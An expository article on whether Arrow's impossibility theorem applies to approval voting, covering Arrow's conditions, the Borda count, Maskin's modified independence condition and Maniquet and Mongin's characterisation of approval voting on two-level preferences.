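# Does Arrow's theorem apply to approval voting?

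## What do Arrow's theorem and approval voting each say?

Arrow's impossibility theorem, published by the American economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, concerns rules that combine every voter's ranking of the candidates into a single ranking for the group. Arrow listed a few conditions that one might want such a rule to meet, and proved that no rule meets them all when there are three or more candidates. Approval voting is an election method that several people proposed in the 1970s. Each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Because voters don't rank the candidates, supporters of the method often say that Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the theorem states and what an approval ballot records.

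### Rankings, profiles and rules

Arrow's alternatives can be almost anything, from distributions of income to public projects. In an election they are the candidates, and X is the set of them. The voters are numbered 1 to n. Voter i's ranking is a relation Rᵢ between candidates, where x Rᵢ y means that i likes x at least as much as y. Arrow assumed that this relation is connected, meaning that for any x and y, at least one of x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ x holds. If both hold, the voter is indifferent between x and y. Arrow also assumed that the relation is transitive, so x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z together imply x Rᵢ z. A relation with both properties is called a weak order ("weak" because it allows ties), or here simply a ranking. If x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not, the voter strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y. Three candidates allow 13 rankings: six with no ties, six with two candidates tied, and one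 with all three tied.

A profile is a list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ with one ranking for each voter. Three voters and three candidates give 13³, or 2,197, possible profiles if ties are allowed. A social welfare function f turns each admissible profile into one collective ranking R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) stresses that we look for f before knowing what the voters prefer. We can picture f as a table with a row for each admissible profile and a collective ranking at the end of each row. Most of Arrow's conditions can be checked without comparing the collective rankings in different rows, but the most disputed one requires that comparison.

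The obvious rule to try is majority voting by pairs, which puts x above y if more voters prefer x to y than y to x. The Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 that these majorities can form a cycle, even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose three voters rank the candidates, best first, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A goes above B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B goes above C. Transitivity then requires A to go above C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever candidate the group picks, two of the three voters prefer some other candidate. If the group votes on two candidates first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if it is between B and C.

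### The five conditions and the theorem

Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), began from this example and asked whether some other rule could do better. Condorcet and his contemporaries had examined particular rules one at a time. Arrow went the other way, listing properties first and then asking which rules have them. In the form now standard, the conditions are these:

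1. Unrestricted domain (U): f returns an answer for every possible list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of rankings of X, however odd the opinions in it.
2. Social ordering (SO): whatever the profile, the answer R is itself a ranking, connected and transitive. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto (WP): if x Pᵢ y for every voter i, then x P y, where P is the strict part of R. A unanimous strict preference carries over to the group.
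4. Non-dictatorship (D): there is no voter d such that x P_d y implies x P y for every pair of candidates and every profile in the domain.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. In symbols, write Rᵢ|{x,y} for the part of Rᵢ that concerns x and y alone. If Rᵢ|{x,y} = Rᵢ*|{x,y} for every voter i, then f⟨Rᵢ⟩|{x,y} = f⟨Rᵢ*⟩|{x,y}.

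Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function satisfies all of U, SO, WP, D and IIA when X has more than two members and the number of voters is finite.

Other sources count the conditions differently. Arrow built SO into the definition of a social welfare function, and Gaertner's textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* does the same, which leaves four. Arrow's 1950 paper also had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. The first was that a candidate who rises in some voters' rankings, while nothing else changes, must not fall relative to any other candidate in the collective ranking. The second was that voters must be able to reverse the collective order of any pair of candidates. Arrow derived weak Pareto from these two conditions and IIA, whereas later statements of the theorem assume it.

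The theorem is about what can happen under a rule, not how often it happens. Arrow noted that under majority voting a cycle "need not occur", and many profiles do give a consistent majority ranking. But U covers all profiles, so a single profile that produces a cycle is enough for majority voting to fail the conditions. With only two candidates, cycles are impossible, and simple majority meets all five conditions.

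None of the five conditions is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that fails it and meets the other four. Majority voting by pairs fails only SO. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking fails only D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example that fails only WP, a ranking fixed in advance that no vote can alter. It makes sense to give up U if the voters' opinions are known to have some structure. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and every voter likes them less and less as one moves away from a favourite in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities then never cycle if the number of voters is odd, so majority voting over such profiles meets every condition except U. The best-known rule that fails only IIA is the Borda count.

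### A Borda count in which IIA fails

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that voters rank all the candidates and that each candidate earn points for their place on each voter's list. With four candidates, a first place can be worth four points, a second place three, a third two and a last place one. The group then ranks the candidates by their totals. The two profiles below differ in one voter's list.

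| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A B C D | A C D B |
| Voter 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Voter 3 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Points for A | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Points for B | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

Voter 1 has moved B from second place to last. In both profiles voter 1 prefers A to B, and voters 2 and 3 prefer B to A, so under IIA the two candidates must finish in the same order both times. But B leads by a point in the first profile and A leads by a point in the second, because voter 1 changed how B ranks against C and D.

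The same four candidates stand in both profiles. IIA concerns changes in voters' preferences while the candidates stay the same. It is easy to confuse with a different condition, that a losing candidate's withdrawal should not change the winner. Arrow added to the confusion with his own example, in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their lists of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem says this example doesn't illustrate IIA, because a death changes which candidates are available but may leave everyone's preferences unchanged. Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow mixed up the two conditions.

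The table can also be read as an example of strategic voting. Suppose that voter 1 holds the opinions in the first column but writes down the list in the second. The second column then contains ballots, and only two of the three match what the voters think. Nobody's preferences have changed, but A, voter 1's favourite, now wins. Borda reportedly answered the objection that voters could do this by saying that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

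### Approval voting

An approval ballot is a set of any number of candidates. Each candidate in the set gets one vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn set out the theory of the method in *Approval Voting* (1978), where they noted that there are 2ᵐ possible ballots with m candidates. Voting for everybody has the same effect on the result as voting for nobody, so 2ᵐ − 1 of the ballots are effectively different. With three candidates, that gives voters seven effectively different ballots, compared with four under plurality voting (one vote for one candidate, or an abstention).

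Approval voting came out of annoyance with plurality voting. Robert Weber, later an economist at Northwestern University, describes its origin in his own article, also called *Approval Voting*. In 1970, when he was a graduate student at Cornell, in New York State, the conservative James Buckley won the state's US Senate race with 39 percent of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split the rest, 37 percent to 24. A year later, the Democratic nominee won Ithaca's mayoral election with 29.1 percent, against 28.9 percent for the Republican nominee and a combined 31.8 percent for two independent Republicans. Weber had backed losers both times. He proposed letting voters support more than one candidate, and according to WhyDoMath's *Approval Voting and Its Use in Professional Societies*, he also coined the name.

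Brams and Fishburn report an estimate that under approval voting, Goodell would have won the 1970 Senate race with about 59 percent, while Buckley and Ottinger would have received about 55 percent each. Goodell came last in the actual election, but supporters of both his rivals would have added him to their approval ballots. This is a reconstruction, since no one filled in an approval ballot in 1970.

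By Weber's account, Fishburn and William Gehrlein had independently used something very like approval voting to analyse the 1968 presidential election. In the mid-1970s Brams was studying a system in which each voter votes either for or against one candidate. With three candidates this amounts to approval voting, since a vote against C changes the gaps between the totals just as votes for A and B would. Before the method had a name, voters in many Soviet elections could only cross names off a list, in effect approving the names they left. The first large organisations to adopt the method deliberately were scientific ones. *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies* (Brams and Fishburn, 1992) lists four that first used it in society-wide elections in 1987 and 1988, the largest being the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with about 300,000 members.

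### What voters think and what they write down

Brams and Fishburn assume, as Arrow does, that every voter has a connected, transitive ranking of the candidates, possibly with ties, even though the approval ballot doesn't record it. The voter's preference is therefore distinct from the ballot, and under approval voting neither determines the other. A voter who ranks the candidates ABC may reasonably approve A alone, or A and B. A ballot approving A and B could come from a voter who ranks them ABC, one who ranks them BAC, or one who likes A and B equally and C less.

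Two voters who both rank A over B over C can approve different candidates because they value B differently relative to A and C. Weber models voters as having utilities, numbers that stand for how good each outcome would be for them. He shows that a voter with no idea how the others will vote does best to approve every candidate whose utility is above the average for all the candidates. Suppose one voter's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and another's are 10, 1 and 0. The averages are about 6.3 and 3.7, so the first voter approves A and B and the second approves only A. When there are opinion polls, a voter's choice also depends on which candidates they believe are in a close race, so voters with the same utilities can cast different ballots.

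The two voters in this example have the same ordinal information but different cardinal information. Ordinal information is only the order of the utilities, so replacing 10, 9, 0 with 100, 3, 2, or with any other numbers in the same order, preserves it. Cardinal information also includes the relative size of differences. For the first voter, the step from B up to A is a ninth of the step from C up to B, and for the second voter it is nine times as large. Only changes to the zero and the unit of the scale preserve these ratios, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such a change turns a utility function U into aU + b, with a greater than zero, so 10, 9, 0 can become 25, 23, 5, but not 100, 3, 2. Neither kind of information is enough to compare one person's utilities with another's. It takes a further assumption to say that the first voter's 10 is worth as much as the second voter's 10. Arrow,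 who thought such comparisons meaningless, allowed only rankings in his framework.

Whether Arrow's theorem covers approval voting depends on whether we treat the input to f as the rankings voters have in mind or the sets of names on their ballots. It also depends on whether we treat a mark on the ballot as the higher of two labels or as some measure of how much more the voter likes one candidate than another.

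## Why is the theorem stated for rankings?

Arrow's subject in 1950 was welfare economics, the study of which policies leave a society better off. Jeremy Bentham and his utilitarian followers had proposed adding up everyone's utility and picking the policy with the largest total. The British economist Lionel Robbins rejected cardinal utility altogether in 1932, and by the 1940s many economists had replaced such sums with a weaker test, under which a state of society is optimal if no change would benefit one person without harming another. As Arrow pointed out, this test leaves most questions open. Abolishing a tax on a single good, for instance, can benefit everyone if the government also redistributes some income, but many redistributions would achieve this, and the test doesn't determine which is best. To choose among them, a society needs a ranking of all its options. Arrow asked whether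 it could build one from each person's own ranking, with no other information about utility.

### Measuring utility and adding it up

Arrow assumed in his 1950 paper that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", so that a ranking describes a person's tastes completely. We can check a person's stated ranking against their behaviour by offering them a choice between A and B and seeing which they take. Arrow observed that a person's choices between two options at a time determine their whole ranking, and therefore what they would choose from any larger set.

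The economist Eric Maskin disputes one of Arrow's conditions in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), but he defends ordinal input on much the same ground. Nobody knows of an experiment that would verify how much more a voter likes A than B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern came closest, with a general method for constructing utilities from choices between lotteries. For example, a voter with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance of C. Maskin replies that the method measures attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference, and that these attitudes have doubtful moral relevance when the candidates aren't lotteries. Voters asked for their utilities would also have a reason to exaggerate them even with only two candidates, a reason they don't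 have under simple majority voting.

In his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow gave an argument that would hold even if the measurement worked. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he described a person's utility as "a psychic magnitude in his mind", and thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The lottery method illustrates the problem because it doesn't fix the unit of each voter's scale. If voter 1 has utilities of 10 for A and 0 for B, and voter 2 has 0 for A and 6 for B, then A has the larger total, 10 to 6. Doubling voter 2's numbers represents the same preferences equally well, but it gives B the larger total, 12 to 10.

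Not everyone accepts this. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparing utilities between people is legitimate in the theory of voting. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames logical positivism, roughly the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if some observation could test it, and thinks economists applied it without reflection. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem doesn't cover ballots that grade the candidates. None of this affects the proof, but the restriction to rankings rests on a view about which information about voters is usable, and someone who rejects that view has little reason to accept the restriction.

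### What IIA adds

A function of rankings can't treat the voters with utilities of 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 differently, but it can treat a voter who ranks A and B next to each other differently from one who puts several candidates between them. The Borda count does this, which is why it fails IIA. Arrow said explicitly that the rankings requirement and IIA work together. Taking only rankings as input rules out comparing people's utilities "by some form of direct measurement", and IIA rules out comparing them by way of the other alternatives.

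Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state that a rule meets IIA if and only if it splits into separate functions, one for each pair of candidates. The function for A and B uses only a list of who prefers A, who prefers B and who is indifferent. Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, distinguishes ordinalism, the principle that only the order of people's preferences counts, from localism, the principle that only the options being compared count. A rule can satisfy either principle without the other. The Borda count is ordinal but not local. Adding up utilities is local, since the totals for A and B don't involve C, but it isn't ordinal.

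Maskin remarks in passing that approval voting isn't, strictly speaking, a social welfare function, because it relies on cardinal data. He is right that it isn't one if the inputs are rankings, since a voter's ranking doesn't determine which candidates they approve. But the missing information may not be cardinal, because an approval may record only that a candidate is above some line the voter has drawn.

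### Which alternatives are irrelevant?

In the second edition of his book (1963), Arrow defended IIA by appealing to observation again. He argued that we could ideally observe people's preferences among the options open to society, but not their preferences among other options. IIA "extends the requirement of observability one step farther". His 1950 paper has a moral version of the same thought. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair distribution of bread and wine, in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then an accident destroys all the wine. Arrow thought the wine-lovers had no claim to extra bread, because a taste for something unattainable shouldn't affect the choice among attainable things. He called this a value judgment.

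Both arguments concern options that nobody can have. Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that IIA also excludes preferences about options that people can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Whether the voters collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush shouldn't depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln. But under IIA it mustn't depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader either, although Nader was on the ballot and preferences about him were as easy to observe as any others in that election. Mackie charges that defenders of IIA argue from a sense of "irrelevant" that fits Lincoln to one that also includes Nader.

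The argument from observability fails even if a collective ranking is read as a contingency plan, in which whichever of Gore and Bush ranks higher is the one society should choose if only those two were available. Nader would then be as unavailable as Lincoln. This reading is close to Arrow's own formulation of IIA, which was about choices from each possible set of available options. But the argument covers one given set of available options, whereas Arrow's condition covers every set at once, a point for which the Encyclopedia cites a 1973 paper by Hansson. Nader is available when the voters fill in their ballots, so they can record their opinions of him whatever happens to him later.

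Iain McLean defends IIA on different grounds, arguing that voting rules without it are open to gross manipulation, such as dishonestly ranking a strong rival low under the Borda count. That is a good reason to worry about whether voters will rank candidates honestly, but it doesn't show that their real opinions of Nader are irrelevant to whether Gore or Bush is the better choice for them as a group.

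### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin grants that IIA has one compelling justification, which is that it prevents vote splitting. In an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35 percent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25 percent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Under plurality voting Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had moved him to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would have won with 60 percent. Every voter's preference between Kasich and Trump is the same in both cases, so under IIA the two must finish in the same order both times.

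But IIA applies equally to the next pair of profiles, where Maskin thinks it is too strict. The scores are Borda scores, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 45 percent of voters | A C B | A B C |
| 55 percent of voters | B A C | B A C |
| Points for A | 3 × 45 + 2 × 55 = 245 | 3 × 45 + 2 × 55 = 245 |
| Points for B | 1 × 45 + 3 × 55 = 210 | 2 × 45 + 3 × 55 = 255 |

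Nobody changes their order of A and B, yet A leads in the first profile and B in the second. Maskin defends the switch by treating C's position as evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one of A and B to the other. To an outsider who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates, every way of assigning a given set of utilities to them is equally likely. If the utilities are 10, 6 and 0, the gap between A and B is 10 when C is between them, 4 when C is at the bottom and 6 when C is at the top. For any three different numbers, the gap is largest when C is in the middle, so on average it is larger for voters who rank C between A and B. According to Maskin, the outsider can infer nothing more from the rankings.

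This gives only limited information about intensity. It holds on average, and it can't distinguish a voter with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 from one with 10, 1 and 0. It also depends on ignorance about the candidates. If C is a near copy of B, a voter who ranks A, C, B may see almost no difference between C and B, so C's place in the middle is no sign of an unusually strong preference for A over B. Maskin answers that a society often chooses its voting rule long before it knows who the candidates will be, so it can't tell in advance which will be copies.

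His modified condition, MIIA, requires the collective ranking of x and y to be the same in two profiles if each voter

1. ranks x and y the same way in both, and
2. ranks the same number of other candidates between x and y in both.

IIA has only the first clause of MIIA. The second clause exempts the switch in the table, where C moves out from between A and B on 45 percent of the lists. It doesn't exempt the Rubio case, because Rubio moves from above both rivals to below both and is never between them. Plurality voting therefore fails MIIA as well.

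In the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in February 2025, Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets MIIA and six other conditions. He assumes that no voter is indifferent between candidates, and that there are so many voters that only their proportions matter (formally, a continuum). The other conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain, as in Arrow's theorem.
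- Anonymity: if voters swap rankings with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises against y on some voters' lists, x doesn't fall against y in the result, and a tie between them breaks in favour of x.
- Ranking consistency: if we divide the electorate into parts and every part produces the same collective ranking, without ties, then the candidate at the top of it also comes top in the whole electorate.
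- Continuity: if x is at least level with y in a series of profiles that approach some limit, x is at least level with y in the limit too.

Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship then follow. Profiles made up only of Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, CAB and BCA, show where Borda's points come from. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, A and B must tie. If A came above B, then by neutrality and anonymity B would come above C and C above A, which is a cycle, and putting B above A would also lead to a cycle. Voters with ABC or CAB put A one place above B, while voters with BCA put B two places above A. Under MIIA, only these placements affect how A and B are ranked, so A and B tie whenever two-thirds of the voters hold ABC or CAB, however they divide between the two. By positive responsiveness, A beats B if that share is larger and loses if it is smaller. So one voter who puts B two places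 above A cancels two voters who put A one place above B, as in the Borda count. Under majority voting, A would beat B with any share over half.

That cancelling is a comparison between people, of the kind Arrow refused to make. Maskin acknowledges this, and notes that none of his conditions mentions such comparisons, which emerge only when all the conditions apply together. Someone who shares Arrow's view that the comparisons are meaningless can take the theorem as a reason to keep IIA. The Borda count also has a drawback, shown in the first profile of the table. B is the first choice of 55 percent of the voters and would beat A by 55 to 45 if C withdrew, but A wins. Maskin doesn't count C as a spoiler, since C takes no first places from B, though B's supporters might disagree.

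Later papers tested how much Maskin's theorem depends on its details. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studied three-candidate rules that meet MIIA but are far from Borda. Gendler's *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with four or more candidates and any finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and MIIA. These are the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and a rule that always declares a tie. Weak Pareto eliminates the last two. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended Maskin's own theorem to finite electorates by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much. But Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weakened IIA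 in another way, combined it with five other axioms, and arrived at a method other than the Borda count.

### How the proof uses the rankings

Arrow's other conditions, together with the full version of IIA, imply a dictator. Suppose f meets U, SO, WP and IIA. Call a group of voters decisive for A over B if A ranks above B whenever every member prefers A to B, whatever the other voters prefer. The usual proof shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs, and then that some smaller group is too.

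Suppose A comes out above B when everyone in a group G prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. By IIA, this happens in every profile with that split. Now let everyone in G rank A above B above C, and let everyone else put B first, with A and C below it in any order. A comes above B because the voters split on that pair as before. B comes above C by weak Pareto, since all voters prefer B to C. By transitivity, A comes above C. We placed no restriction on how the people outside G rank A against C, so by IIA, A comes above C whenever everyone in G prefers A to C, which means G is decisive for A over C.

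That move replaced B with C, and a second one replaces A with C. Suppose everyone in G ranks C above A above B, and everyone else puts A last and ranks B and C in any order. C comes above A by weak Pareto, and A comes above B as before, so C comes above B. Repeating the two moves covers all six ordered pairs of A, B and C, and every other pair if there are more candidates. In his 1950 paper, Arrow works through the six pairs one by one for a society of two people.

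The next step shrinks the group. All the voters together are decisive for every pair, by weak Pareto. Take any such group with two or more members and split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂. As in Condorcet's example, let G₁ rank the candidates ABC, let G₂ rank them BCA, and let any voters outside the group rank them CAB. Everyone in G₁ and G₂ prefers B to C, so B comes above C. If A also comes above C, then G₁ has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers C to A, and by the first step G₁ is decisive for every pair. If A doesn't come above C, then C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B is above A. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so G₂ is decisive for every pair. Either way, a smaller group is decisive for every pair. If the number of voters is finite, we can keep splitting until one voter remains, and that voter is a dictator.

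Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule that meets U, WP, IIA and D will, for some profile, produce a cycle through every candidate.

The steps of the decisive-group proof all use voters who place three candidates on three separate levels:

| Step | Inside the group | Outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| From A over B to A over C | A, B, C: three levels | B first, then A and C in any order: three levels unless A and C tie |
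| From A over B to C over B | C, A, B: three levels | A last, B and C above it in any order: three levels unless B and C tie |
| Shrinking the group | A, B, C in one part and B, C, A in the other: three levels | C, A, B: three levels |

A voter who sorts the candidates into only two classes can't strictly prefer A to B and B to C. If every voter does this, neither the spreading step nor the shrinking step of the proof works, although this alone doesn't rule out another proof of the same result.

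## Does approval voting meet Arrow's conditions when voters sort candidates into only two classes?

If every voter sorts the candidates into at most two classes, approval voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, so Arrow's conclusion does not hold in this case. Checking this requires treating approval voting as a social welfare function that ranks all the candidates by their number of approvals. Most of the literature treats it as a rule that only picks winners, but Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, study the full ranking. They point out that the ranking makes sense even without an election, for instance in a poll that asks people which candidates are satisfactory.

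### Ballots as two-level rankings

If a voter approves A and B out of four candidates, we can read the ballot as a ranking with A and B on the upper level and C and D on the lower one. The voter is then indifferent between A and B, indifferent between C and D, and strictly prefers both A and B to both C and D. Economists call such preferences dichotomous. Approving everyone and approving no one both express complete indifference, so with three candidates there are seven effectively different ballots, one for each of the seven rankings with one or two levels. A voter cannot express the other six rankings, which have no ties, on an approval ballot. With four candidates, only 15 of the 75 possible rankings have at most two levels, and with five candidates only 31 of 541 do.

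Now take any two candidates x and y. Suppose that b voters approve both, p voters approve x but not y, and q voters approve y but not x. Then

approvals of x − approvals of y = (b + p) − (b + q) = p − q.

If p voters rank x above y on their ballots and q voters rank y above x, x's majority margin over y is p − q. This is also the difference between their approval totals, so approval voting ranks the candidates the same way as majority voting by pairs.

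Majority voting ranks candidates by their approval totals here, so it can't cycle. Margins are differences between these totals, so x's margin over z equals x's margin over y plus y's margin over z. In Condorcet's example, A leads B by one vote and B leads C by one, so A would lead C by two if margins added up this way. Instead, A trails C by one, which is possible only because the voters rank the candidates on three levels.

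The economist Ken-ichi Inada was the first to show that majority voting is consistent in the two-level case. His paper *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule* (1964) gave several conditions that guarantee consistency, generalising or modifying two that Arrow had found. *Collective Choice for Simple Preferences* (Ju, 2010) proves the two-level case by counting the voters who hold each of the seven possible rankings of three candidates and adding two inequalities. This result doesn't need an odd number of voters, unlike Black's result about candidates on a line. It also doesn't require voters to agree on how the candidates are related, since each voter can divide them in any way.

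But every voter must sort the candidates into at most two classes. In an example of Inada's that Ju repeats, four voters prefer A to B and B to C, and four others like B and C equally and prefer both to A. In pairwise votes, A ties with B and with C, four to four. Transitivity then requires B and C to tie, but B beats C four to none.

When every voter has at most two levels, several voting methods coincide. A candidate with more approvals than anyone else beats every other candidate head to head, and so is the Condorcet winner. Ceron and Gonzalez (2019), in *A characterization of Approval Voting without the approval balloting assumption*, note that approval voting also agrees with a suitably adapted Borda count. Suppose there are four candidates, the places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and tied candidates split the points for their places equally. A voter who approves one candidate gives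 that candidate 4 points and the others 2 each. Approving two gives them 3.5 each and the others 1.5, and approving three gives them 3 each and the other 1. An approved candidate always gets two points more than an unapproved one, so the Borda ranking matches the approval ranking. This Borda count therefore also meets IIA on two-level rankings.

### Checking the conditions

Approval voting fares as follows on two-level rankings:

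- Social ordering (SO): approval totals put the candidates in a connected and transitive order, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto (WP): if every voter strictly prefers x to y, then every voter approves x and nobody approves y. With n voters, x leads by n to 0.
- Non-dictatorship (D): suppose voter d approves only x and everyone else approves only y. With two voters x and y tie, and with more voters y is ahead. Either way, d's preference for x doesn't prevail.
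- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the gap between x and y is p − q, which depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. A voter who switches from approving both to approving neither takes one approval from each, so the gap stays the same.
- Unrestricted domain (U): this fails, because the rule has no answer for a profile that contains a ranking such as ABC.

On this reading, approval voting escapes Arrow's theorem in the same way as majority voting with candidates on a line, by restricting the rankings that voters may hold. It doesn't escape by using cardinal information, because a voter with only two levels has none beyond the order. There is only one difference in utility, with no other to compare it with. If the approved candidates have a utility of 10 and the others 0, we can turn these numbers into 7 and 6, or any other pair in the same order, by changing the zero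 and the unit.

Adding up approvals treats one voter's step from the lower level to the upper as equal to another's, but that doesn't by itself compare utilities between people. Majority voting also gives every voter's preference the same weight, and it uses only rankings.

### Why no other rule will do

Maniquet and Mongin also prove that if there are at least three candidates and two voters, and voters may submit any ranking with at most two levels, then approval voting is the only social welfare function that satisfies IIA, weak Pareto, anonymity and Pareto indifference. Anonymity, which Maskin also assumed, is much stronger than non-dictatorship. Pareto indifference requires two candidates to tie if every voter is indifferent between them.

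The proof repeatedly uses an extra candidate as a copy of another one. Each voter puts the copy on the same level as the original, so the copy never requires a third level.

1. Names don't matter. Suppose the voters who prefer A to B in one profile are the same as those who prefer C to D in another, and likewise for the voters with the opposite preference. Construct a profile in which every voter ranks A and B as before, with C level with A and D level with B. By Pareto indifference, A ties with C and B ties with D, so C and D finish in the same order as A and B. IIA extends this to every profile with the same split. The argument needs an extra step when the two pairs overlap. The result is a strong form of neutrality.
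2. One supporter is enough if nobody objects. Suppose that voter 1 prefers A to B, everyone else is indifferent, and A still doesn't come above B. Now let voter 1 approve A, let voter 2 approve A and C, and let everyone else be indifferent among all three. Only voter 1 prefers A to C, so A doesn't come above C. Only voter 2 prefers C to B, so C doesn't come above B. Hence A doesn't come above B with two supporters either. Adding supporters one at a time, we find that A wouldn't come above B even if everyone preferred A, which contradicts weak Pareto.
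3. One more supporter breaks a tie. Suppose A and B tie, and then one indifferent voter comes to prefer A. Let C be level with A for that voter and level with B for everyone else. A ties with C, because the voters split over them as they did over A and B before the change. C comes above B by step 2, so A comes above B.
4. Equal support means a tie. Suppose as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A, and let the two camps swap ballots. By anonymity the result stays the same, but by neutrality A and B must trade places. They can do both only if they tie. By step 3, any surplus of supporters then puts a candidate ahead.

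This is the ranking by p − q. The theorem needs all four conditions. If we give the incumbent one extra approval, only Pareto indifference fails. Weak Pareto still holds because a candidate whom everyone prefers leads by at least two approvals before we add the extra one. A rule that copies one voter's ranking fails only anonymity, and a rule that always declares a tie fails only weak Pareto.

Maniquet and Mongin's example of a rule that fails only IIA gives each voter one vote, divided equally among the candidates they approve. If voter 1 approves A and voter 2 approves B, then A and B tie with one vote each. If voter 1 also approves C, A drops to half a vote and B goes ahead, although neither voter has changed their opinion of A against B. The approval ballot alone therefore doesn't ensure IIA, and approval voting also relies on counting each approval the same, however many candidates the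 voter approves.

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, Kenneth May (1952) characterised majority voting for two candidates using anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness (the tie-breaking property in step 3). With only two candidates, no voter can sort them into more than two levels. In *Some Aggregative Theory of Dichotomous Evaluations*, an early draft of their work, Maniquet and Mongin (2011) argue that the number of levels is what matters, and that limiting the number of candidates is a needlessly blunt way to limit it. May's theorem then becomes a special case of a result about any number of candidates.

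Ju had already extended May's approach to two-level rankings. Among social welfare functions, only majority voting and the rule that always declares a tie satisfy his conditions of anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that x can't fall behind y when support for x against y grows or stays the same. Maniquet and Mongin's version is closer to Arrow's theorem because it starts from IIA and derives neutrality.

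Ju also proves that rules with his three properties never produce a strict cycle on two-level rankings, even if they fail to produce a transitive ranking. For example, a rule might put x above y only if x has at least two more approvals, and otherwise declare a tie. If A, B and C have two, one and zero approvals, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A is above C. This isn't a ranking in Arrow's sense, but there is still a candidate whom nobody beats.

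Parallel results hold for rules that only pick winners. Vorsatz, in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, characterises approval voting by anonymity, neutrality, strict monotonicity and strategyproofness (no voter can gain by misreporting). Brandl and Peters, in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight more characterisations.

### A dictator returns if the result has two levels

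So far, each voter has ranked the candidates on two levels, while the collective ranking could have as many levels as there are different approval totals. Maniquet and Mongin's other theorem covers the case where the collective ranking is also limited to two levels. In that case, with at least three candidates, any rule that satisfies IIA and weak Pareto has a dictator.

A two-level version of approval voting puts the winners on the upper level and everyone else on the lower. If all the candidates tie, they share one level. This version satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator, so it must fail IIA. Maniquet and Mongin show this with two voters and three candidates.

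| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 approves | A | A, C |
| Voter 2 approves | C | C |
| Approvals for A, B and C | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Upper level | A, C | C |
| Lower level | B | A, B |

Voter 1 prefers A to B throughout, and voter 2 is always indifferent between them. Yet A is above B before the change and level with B after it, because voter 1 now also approves C. The ordinary approval ranking keeps A above B both times, by one approval to none, but reducing that ranking to two levels erases A's lead over B when C moves ahead of A. A can fall level with B this way but never below B, because the margin between them hasn't changed.

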